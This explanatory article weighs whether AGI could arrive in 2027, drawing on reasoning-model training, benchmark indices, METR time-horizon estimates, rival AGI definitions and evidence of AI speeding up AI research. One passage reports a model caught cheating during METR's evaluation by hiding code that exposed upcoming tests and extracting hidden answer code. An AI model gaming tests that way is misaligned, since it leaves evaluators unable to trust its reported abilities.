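# Whether AGI could arrive in 2027, judged from the benchmark results of reasoning models

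## Reasoning models, benchmarks and the meanings of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's, unlike a program that only plays chess. Researchers disagree over how to define it precisely and when it might exist. Since 2024, several prominent forecasters have named 2027. Much of their evidence comes from reasoning models, which are language models that developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and scores on hard tests in mathematics, science and programming have risen steeply since. In *State of AI Report 2026*, his yearly survey of the field, the investor Nathan Benaich (2026) writes that models now approach the maximum scores within months on benchmarks meant to challenge them for years.

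Sceptics answer that the tests closely resemble the material the models were trained on, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model would handle an unfamiliar problem. The dispute depends partly on how the training works, because the method determines which tasks models easily get better at.

### How developers train a reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which a developer runs trillions of words of text and code through a neural network. At each position, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. After pretraining, the network can reproduce grammar, facts, programming languages and much of the way people set out an argument. It can also produce text that looks like a solution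 but isn't, because pretraining rewards only likeness to existing text.

Reinforcement learning changes the training objective to solving problems whose answers a machine can check, such as competition questions with numerical answers or software that must pass a set of tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, including its working. A checker gives one point to each correct attempt and none to a wrong one, and the algorithm then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. Researchers call this score a verifiable reward, and it doesn't require anyone to write sample solutions or mark the working.

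The Chinese company DeepSeek published its version of the method in January 2025, with its R1 model. To calculate an attempt's "advantage", the method subtracts the average reward of the group of attempts at that problem from the attempt's own reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. These numbers determine how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages each attempt. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

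This kind of practice therefore works on problems at the edge of what the model can already do, and only where a checker exists. Mathematics and programming supply enormous numbers of such problems, but a machine cannot easily mark a contract negotiation or the choice of a research question. Where answers can be checked, the method is powerful. DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone raised an early version of R1 from 15.6% to over 70% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The model's written working also grew much longer during training, although the reward did not depend on length.

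### Why more computation at answer time raises scores

A language model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, which limits the calculation it can do if it must answer at once. If it writes out intermediate results first, later tokens can use them, so the model can split a long calculation into several shorter steps. Longer reasoning also leaves room to catch an error and start again. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation behind a series of puzzle tests, reports a recent example on its results page *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the foundation's standard software, OpenAI's model scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum.

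Repetition also helps. If a model solves a type of problem one time in five, ten independent attempts have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of including at least one success, which a checker can pick out. Without a checker, one can take the most common answer, which raised the score of DeepSeek's early R1 to 86.7% on the same competition. Real attempts are not independent, though, because a model that misreads a problem tends to misread it the same way each time.

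*What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that these gains were largely a one-off. It says that going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible in 2024 and 2025, but that the world does not have enough chips to give models ten or a hundred minutes for every ordinary question.

That is a good reason not to extrapolate the first jump directly, but a weaker reason to expect a stall, because the price of a given result has been falling. Benaich cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that reaching a fixed benchmark score has become about 47% cheaper each quarter since 2023, which is roughly a thirteen-fold drop each year. Answer-time computation is also only one of the four drivers of progress that Benjamin Todd (2026) counts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The others are pretraining,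 reinforcement learning and the software around the model, and Todd judged in October 2026 that all four were still working.

### What a benchmark score contains

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Models train on a large part of the internet, so if a benchmark's questions and answers are online, a model may have trained on them, in which case its score reflects memory as well as skill. Test-makers therefore leave some tasks unpublished as a held-out test set. ARC Prize reports its headline results on what it calls a semi-private set, which it does not publish but does use to test commercial models.

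A held-out test set prevents a model from recalling the answers, but the model may still have practised on thousands of similar problems. Such practice matters more than recall for the argument about AGI, because it makes a good score poor evidence that the model can solve other kinds of problems. Researchers call those other problems out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ from the training data in some specified way, such as content, length or the combination of steps.

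The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its task, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Benaich describes a controlled study in which changing the tools, context and feedback around one model, GLM-5.1, but not its weights, raised its success rate from 52.5% to 65.5% on 100 programming tasks. The sample is small, but the effect also appears elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its earlier reasoning between steps. A published score therefore reflects the model, harness and computing budget together, and two scores that differ in all three are weak evidence of which model is better.

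Once the best models score close to full marks on a benchmark, it is saturated and no longer separates them. The results then show that the models have passed a certain level, but not by how much.

### How 2027 became the contested year

Much of the interest in 2027 comes from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He based this on counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power behind leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added about as much again, so effective computing power grew roughly tenfold each year. Between 2019 and 2023, this kind of growth had taken OpenAI's models from GPT-2, which he likened to a preschooler, to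 GPT-4, which he likened to a bright high-school student. He expected a jump of similar size by the end of 2027. He also added gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use ability it already has, such as giving it room to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's o1, which appeared three months later, fitted that description well. The comparison with school ages is the weak part of the argument, because nobody has a scale for converting computing power into years of schooling.

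*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company's systems take over programming and then AI research itself. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) summarises the scenario as running from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. Many readers took the title for the authors' central estimate. In a November 2025 note, the authors explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year (their mode) and that their medians were somewhat later.

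The most likely year for AGI to arrive can differ from the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year. The median falls in 2029.

This confusion affected coverage of a new model that the same group, the AI Futures Project, published at the end of 2025. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* presented the change as a delay of about three years and quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, as now expecting "around 2030". The project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* that the Independent and others had compared its old mode with its new medians. Its forecasts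 had moved later, but by less than the headlines implied. The shift extended beyond this group. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026*, an investor's account, describes "AGI in 2027" as common talk in Silicon Valley until people gradually began to back away from it in June 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, ruled out AGI in 2026 or 2027.

During 2026 the forecast dates became earlier again. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts for the automation of coding earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November, the project's forecasters expected one of its main research milestones to be reached in 2027 after all.

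Between those two updates, on 8 October, the State of AI Report made the boldest and least detailed version of the claim. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine forecasts, the last of which reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The other eight each describe an event, such as an agent halving its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without an upgrade to the model.

The "AGI 2027" prediction doesn't define AGI, although the State of AI Report (2026) says, in its account of how it grades itself, that every prediction has a named event, a threshold and a deadline. This one has at most a deadline, and the report may grade it before the deadline passes. Forecasts are graded in the following year's edition, and if that edition also appears in October, almost three months of the year will remain. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on whether anyone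 can grade the prediction, found only one stated reason for it, that AI is advancing very fast. He contrasts it with a forecast from the year before, that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from AI agents while spending on agent advertising reached $5 billion. That forecast failed, and its numbers made the failure informative. Lee also suggests that leaving AGI undefined may be more honest, because choosing a definition nearly decides the answer. This defence is weaker because the forecast still gives a date.

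Other people fill such a gap themselves. *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*, an article on the Hong Kong news site etnet, told readers that the report predicts an AI beyond the broad intellectual level of humans, but this is the site's own interpretation. Benaich left AGI out of the three forecasts he singled out in his launch essay, where he also called the abilities of leading models uneven.

### Rival definitions

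Several groups define AGI more exactly. ARC Prize defines it by the speed of learning. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records, defines it by professional performance and cost, according to Lee. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks two questions about AGI, each with a list of tests that a single system must pass. *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, draws on the psychology of human intelligence and scores a system on ten abilities, each worth 10%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored a little under 60% overall and almost nothing for storing new long-term memories.

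The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI and instead forecasts milestones, including the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), used in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains SAR as a system that can fully automate AI research and TED-AI as one that can do all digital tasks. He warns that people who quote each other's dates are often forecasting different things.

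| Definition or milestone | Threshold | How a strong system could still miss it |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | It needs far more practice than a person to learn something new |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, as Lee reports it | Outperforms top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | It is only average in many professions, or costs too much |
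| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, a test of ambiguous pronouns and a school mathematics exam, and explores the whole of an old video game | Different systems pass different parts |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembles a model car from instructions, and does very well on a broad knowledge exam and on programming problems | It cannot control a robot |
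| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matches or exceeds a well-educated adult across ten cognitive abilities | It keeps no lasting memory of new experience |
| SAR, as Lifland and colleagues describe it | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | It runs experiments superbly and chooses them badly |
| TED-AI | Beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks | The best people still lead in several fields |
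| State of AI Report | None given | Nobody can say |

If a company released a system in the autumn of 2027 that equaled a well-educated adult in all ten abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' list, including memory, it would be AGI by their definition, and the forecasters who named 2027 would be right. It would fall far short of the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, because a well-educated adult is not a top-decile tax lawyer, radiologist and structural engineer. If it had no robot arm, it would also fail to meet the criteria of Metaculus's stronger question, and if it needed twenty times as much practice as a person to master an unfamiliar game, it would not meet ARC Prize's definition. It would not be SAR either, because no AI company would replace its researchers with it.

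Conversely, a system could meet the SAR threshold by replacing every researcher at the company that built it, yet still be mediocre at teaching and unreliable at accounting. Two forecasters can therefore agree on everything a system will be able to do in December 2027 and still give dates for AGI that are twenty years apart.

### From scores to AGI in three steps

With the terms in place, the disputed inference is easy to write down:

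1. The scores of reasoning models measure something general, and not just skill at the kinds of task on which developers train them.
2. The trend in that general ability will hold, or steepen, through 2027.
3. The level it reaches in 2027 is AGI.

Any of these claims could be false even if the others are true. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems might produce models that excel at mathematics and programming but can't transfer that skill to work that lacks a checker. The curve would then be real but would measure something narrower than intelligence. The ability might instead be general but grow more slowly, because chips or money run short or because companies and governments decide to hold back. Even if the ability is general and keeps growing as predicted, the result might still fall short of the forecaster's threshold for AGI.

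A conclusion that depends on three claims all being true is less probable than any one of them. For example, using invented numbers, someone who thinks it 70% likely that the scores measure a general ability, 60% likely that the trend then holds, and 50% likely that the resulting level would count as AGI should give the conclusion a probability of 21%. A person can therefore find every claim plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely.

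The AI Futures Project's argument partly avoids this problem because it needs high scores to reflect ability only in AI research, not in every field. If systems become good enough at AI research, they could speed up the work that supplies the missing abilities, and broad skill would follow a little later. The argument therefore needs a weaker claim about generality but a much stronger one about the trend, which must steepen soon.

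## The case for 2027 from benchmark trends

Forecasters who name 2027 usually extrapolate from a trend, and their strongest case uses two measures of progress. Any one benchmark stays useful for only a year or two, but on a common scale that combines dozens of them, the best models have improved at a fairly steady rate for years. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, and the two measures roughly agree about the speed. If task length keeps growing at this rate, models will be able to complete a month of skilled programming work sometime in 2027. This requires no breakthrough, they argue, and predictions of a slowdown have mostly been wrong so far.

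### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

A single benchmark can't show a long trend, because it separates models only during the short period between near-zero scores and saturation. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind got around this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) by fitting a single equation to the results of many benchmarks. Epoch applies the same method to newer data for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one overall score.

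The equation has a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark. It predicts the model's score on the benchmark as a fraction of full marks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do one can do most of them.

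Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, and each year's new model is 0.55 units more capable than the last. Starting two years before a model reaches 50%, the yearly scores are 4%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 96%. Capability rises by the same amount every year, but someone who watched only this benchmark would see a sudden leap and then an apparent stall. Todd attributes some of his low forecasts to missing this effect. On such a curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%.

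Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They estimated every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty that discourages extreme values. Models tested on both an easy benchmark and a harder one link the two. A chain of these links lets the researchers compare an early model with a recent one even if no single benchmark suits both.

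The units are arbitrary, because adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to zero and its slope to one. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, explains that Epoch rescales its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch also uses each model's best result on each benchmark, whatever the settings, so the index reflects close to the best each model can do.

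The calculation does not use release dates or computing power, so the method does not assume the steady rise over time that it finds. Ho and colleagues estimated that the most capable models gained 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the published scale, that is 13 to 16 points a year, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is used as the anchor.

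The recent rate is much the same. Epoch puts it at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI reports 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's figure covers a shorter period and a different version of the index, so the gap is poor evidence that progress is speeding up.

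However, no score on the index is defined as AGI. At 14 points a year, the best score will be about 17 points higher at the end of 2027 than in early October 2026, but nobody knows what a model with that score could do. Ho and colleagues raise this problem themselves. People who have used both GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have a sense of the difference between them, but they can't infer from this which tasks a model two such steps beyond GPT-5 could do. People who extrapolate from benchmarks therefore turn to a measure in more familiar units.

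### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person, on the assumption that longer tasks are harder. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the three sets of tasks that METR combined to cover models from GPT-2 onwards. The easiest tasks are 66 single steps of a software developer's work, each taking between one and thirty seconds. The hardest are research-engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

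METR records or estimates how long each task takes a person, then measures how often a model succeeds at the tasks. It fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape as in the ECI, to the success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. Task length means the time a person needs, so a model with a sixteen-hour horizon might finish a sixteen-hour task in twenty minutes, or fail at it.

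METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. It put the model's 50% horizon at about sixteen hours, close to the limit of what its tasks could measure, while the 80% horizon was about four hours, according to Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A success rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, and 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the odds halve each time task length doubles. The model should therefore succeed on 67% of eight-hour tasks and 33% of thirty-two-hour ones.

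The obvious weakness of a 50% standard is that it doesn't measure dependable performance, as Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He also objects that METR has no results at 95% or 99%. If the fitted curve holds at those levels, Mythos Preview's horizon would be about 50 minutes at 95% and 10 minutes at 99%, compared with 16 hours at 50%.

Extrapolators can reasonably reply that if the slope of the curve stays the same from model to model, the 95% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon and stays about 4.2 doublings behind it. With a doubling every four months, the stricter standard then pushes back any given milestone by about 17 months, which is still a serious delay for a forecast about a particular year.

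### How fast the horizon has grown

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of its estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024.

These numbers depend a good deal on the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper without any change to the models. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty. The tasks that matter most for recent models are those that take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of these 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

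*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) suggests another reason for caution about the fastest rate. It re-analyses the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The relationship was mostly linear, but between about two and thirty minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

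Leading models crossed much of that easy stretch in 2024, so the 89-day figure probably overstates the underlying pace. A rough correction is to measure growth only after that stretch. METR's estimates rise from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, a doubling every 113 days. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. Still, the corrected doubling time is far shorter than the 196-day average.

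ECI scores imply a similar growth rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts their capability scores to time horizons. Under that formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6 a year, which doubles it about every four months. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so a gain of 14 points a year doubles it every 4.3 months. The agreement is encouraging but partly built in, because both conversions come from METR's own measurements of many of the same models.

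### METR's update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, is METR's latest revision of its time horizon estimates. Its full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

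Such models had been getting harder for METR to measure all year. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a member of METR's staff, describes a set with only 19 software tasks that take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR estimated the model's horizon at twelve hours, but Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from five hours to 66. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about 15 months of progress. Harder tasks would narrow the interval, but they are expensive to time, because a month-long task requires paying a person for a month.

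Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on its standard harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the tests it would later face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR concluded that the model's horizon depended heavily on how these attempts were detected and treated. Counting them as failures underrates a model that could have solved the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for tasks it never solved.

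The new open-ended tasks pose a different problem, because people have to judge the answers. Newsroom America reports that in one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The November update therefore supports the extrapolators' case much more strongly for tasks that a machine can check than for work that depends on judgment.

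### From sixteen hours to a working month

The usual extrapolation is to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours (a year of 2,000 hours divided by twelve). To reach that from Mythos Preview's sixteen hours, the horizon must grow by a factor of 10.4, which is about 3.4 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, this takes 301 days, so counting from mid-March 2026, the horizon reaches a month in January 2027.

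The table repeats the calculation with other doubling times and starting points. The last row uses the working week that Faisal reports, taken as 40 hours and dated to Astra's release in early September 2026. This starting point is the newest of the three but the least certain, because its 50% success rate is an assumption.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
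|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50%, March 2026 | 3.4 | January 2027 | End of April 2027 | January 2028 |
| 4 hours at 80%, March 2026 | 5.4 | July 2027 | About New Year 2028 | February 2029 |
| 40 hours, assumed to be at 50%, September 2026 | 2.1 | March 2027 | May 2027 | October 2027 |

Astra also provides a crude test of these rates. Starting from 16 hours in March, the time horizon would have reached 61 hours by early September if it doubled every 89 days, 43 hours if it doubled every four months, and 29 hours if it doubled every 196 days. Astra's horizon of a working week best fits the four-month rate, which is also the closest of the three to METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach a month at 50% success in spring 2027 and at 80% success around the end of that year.

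The case for 2027 is strongest here because the remaining gap is small enough that even a marked slowdown would not push the 50% date far past the end of the year. The average growth rate since 2019, which includes the slower early years, still gives a date between October 2027 and January 2028.

Even so, extrapolating the trend assumes that whatever has been driving it will continue. Ho and colleagues call their own extrapolation naive because it ignores the drivers and any shortage that might slow them. Extrapolation also assumes that growth stays exponential. Some forecasters expect growth to become faster than exponential, because going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one minute to two. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that people disagree strongly about this and that the choice of growth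 curve can lead to vastly different dates.

The greatest difficulty is deciding what a month-long horizon would prove. A model that completed half of all month-long programming tasks with checkable answers would be extraordinary, but that alone would not meet any of the usual definitions of AGI. The same problem arises even for a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues define as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They say it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to this milestone, or whether any finite one would.

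For this reason they added two other methods in August 2026, which extrapolate AI companies' revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. All three methods gave similar dates, but the authors still disagreed. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. These medians spanned more than two years even though all three people had the same data and a shared model, so the trend line narrows the date less than its neatness suggests. They have since moved their forecasts earlier.

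### Do the scores reflect one general ability?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a general factor of intelligence. The case from benchmark trends similarly assumes that one broad ability explains AI models' scores on different benchmarks. If so, a rising index of those scores is evidence that models are also improving at tasks no benchmark includes.

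Ho and colleagues provide the best evidence that the benchmarks have something in common. Their equation gives each model a single number, yet it explains an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The same number also predicts METR's time horizons well. When the researchers fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%, and SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, predicted horizons worse than guessing the average. An overall score thus contains information that a single benchmark lacks, as one would expect if the benchmarks shared a common factor.

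But correlations like these can arise without a single underlying ability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models generally have more computing power and better training data behind them than older ones. If companies work on mathematics, programming and general knowledge at the same time, scores in all three will rise together even if the skills are quite separate. A fairer test compares models released at about the same time.

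On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the equation predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a benchmark that includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. Developers can evidently improve one kind of skill more than others.

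Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in the easily checked fields of programming and mathematics. It found none on WeirdML V2, a benchmark whose setup has not been a focus of recent training. If one general ability explained all the scores, progress should have accelerated on WeirdML too. Epoch warns that it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the general-factor claim.

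Critics also object that the benchmarks resemble one another in format. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges between its original tasks and real ones. A program can score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. No other agents take part, few tasks involve using a scarce resource well, and very few penalize mistakes. The ECI covers a wider range, including writing, but most benchmarks are also scored automatically because this makes them cheap to run. A general factor extracted from such tests might partly measure skill at self-contained problems with definite answers.

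METR's new judgment tasks are valuable for answering this objection because their format is different. More benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't help, since they would all correlate for the same reason. The models' failure to design a useful evaluation suggests that their general ability, if they have one, extends less far than their programming scores imply. But this result comes from one point in time. Models also failed completely at many mathematical and programming tasks a few years ago, and capability can rise steadily while scores stay at zero, as the logistic curve shows. Only repeated tests can establish whether judgment is improving more slowly or merely started from a lower level.

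### How earlier forecasts fared

Extrapolators can also cite the record of forecasters who trusted the trend less. In October 2026, Todd scored the forecasts that he and others had made over the previous 18 months. Many came from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which Todd joined in August 2025. The panel includes "superforecasters", people with excellent records on geopolitical questions. On most of the measures Todd checked, actual results exceeded the forecasts.

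| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
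| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when company heads said something would happen in six months, people should have expected it in six to eighteen months. He thinks he made his own early mistakes because he was unsure whether the faster growth since 2024 would last. He often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one.

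This is good evidence against assuming that the trend is about to slow. It is weaker evidence for AGI in 2027, because most of the questions concerned benchmark scores and revenue. Todd notes that he and most others expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. Scores can evidently reach forecast levels years early without the changes that many people would expect from AGI.

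*AI 2027* made a much bolder forecast. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it, they found that progress overall had moved at 65% of the predicted pace, though the results varied widely. The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a central run of the authors' 2025 model, but at 0.66 times when compared with the published graph, which contained an error.

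The scenario's last stage, from automated coding to superintelligence, begins 21 months after the scenario's publication and ends 33 months after it. The authors calculated that at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, this stage would instead run from month 32 to month 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, and moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

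At the later estimate of 75%, the simple division gives a range of August 2027 to December 2028. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues re-evaluated the predictions and found a pace of 70–90%. Even at 90%, the scenario's last stage would end in spring 2028, unless AI research speeds up by more than the scenario assumed. Mowshowitz, who takes short timelines seriously, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%.

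## The case for 2027 from AI speeding up AI research

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. If the help is substantial, research goes faster, and the next model arrives sooner and helps more than the last. Extrapolating a steady trend would then give a date for AGI that is too late.

Suppose a milestone is three years away at the historical pace. If progress now runs twice as fast, reaching it takes 18 months, which from November 2026 means May 2028. If the pace instead climbs steadily from twice to four times the historical rate, reaching it takes only a year, which means November 2027. The argument for 2027 therefore depends on how fast progress is now and how much of the speed-up comes from AI, because only that part should grow as the models improve.

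### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on both points is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, a small METR team, equivalent to two and a half full-time employees, studied Anthropic's internal data and conducted about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output and internal surveys. It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

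METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's staff also made an overall judgment based on the index, interviews and internal data. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

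METR estimated a higher acceleration than the 1.7 reported in Anthropic's technical document for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR put them on the same timeline as public models by using the date on which most Anthropic employees gained access, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

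Mowshowitz concedes that, based on released models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's newer internal models make a lasting change in that rate more plausible, but relying on them makes the result hard for others to check, at least until Anthropic releases them and independent testers can score them.

### How firm is the factor of two?

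The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or, more importantly, the choice of scale. When METR varied its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

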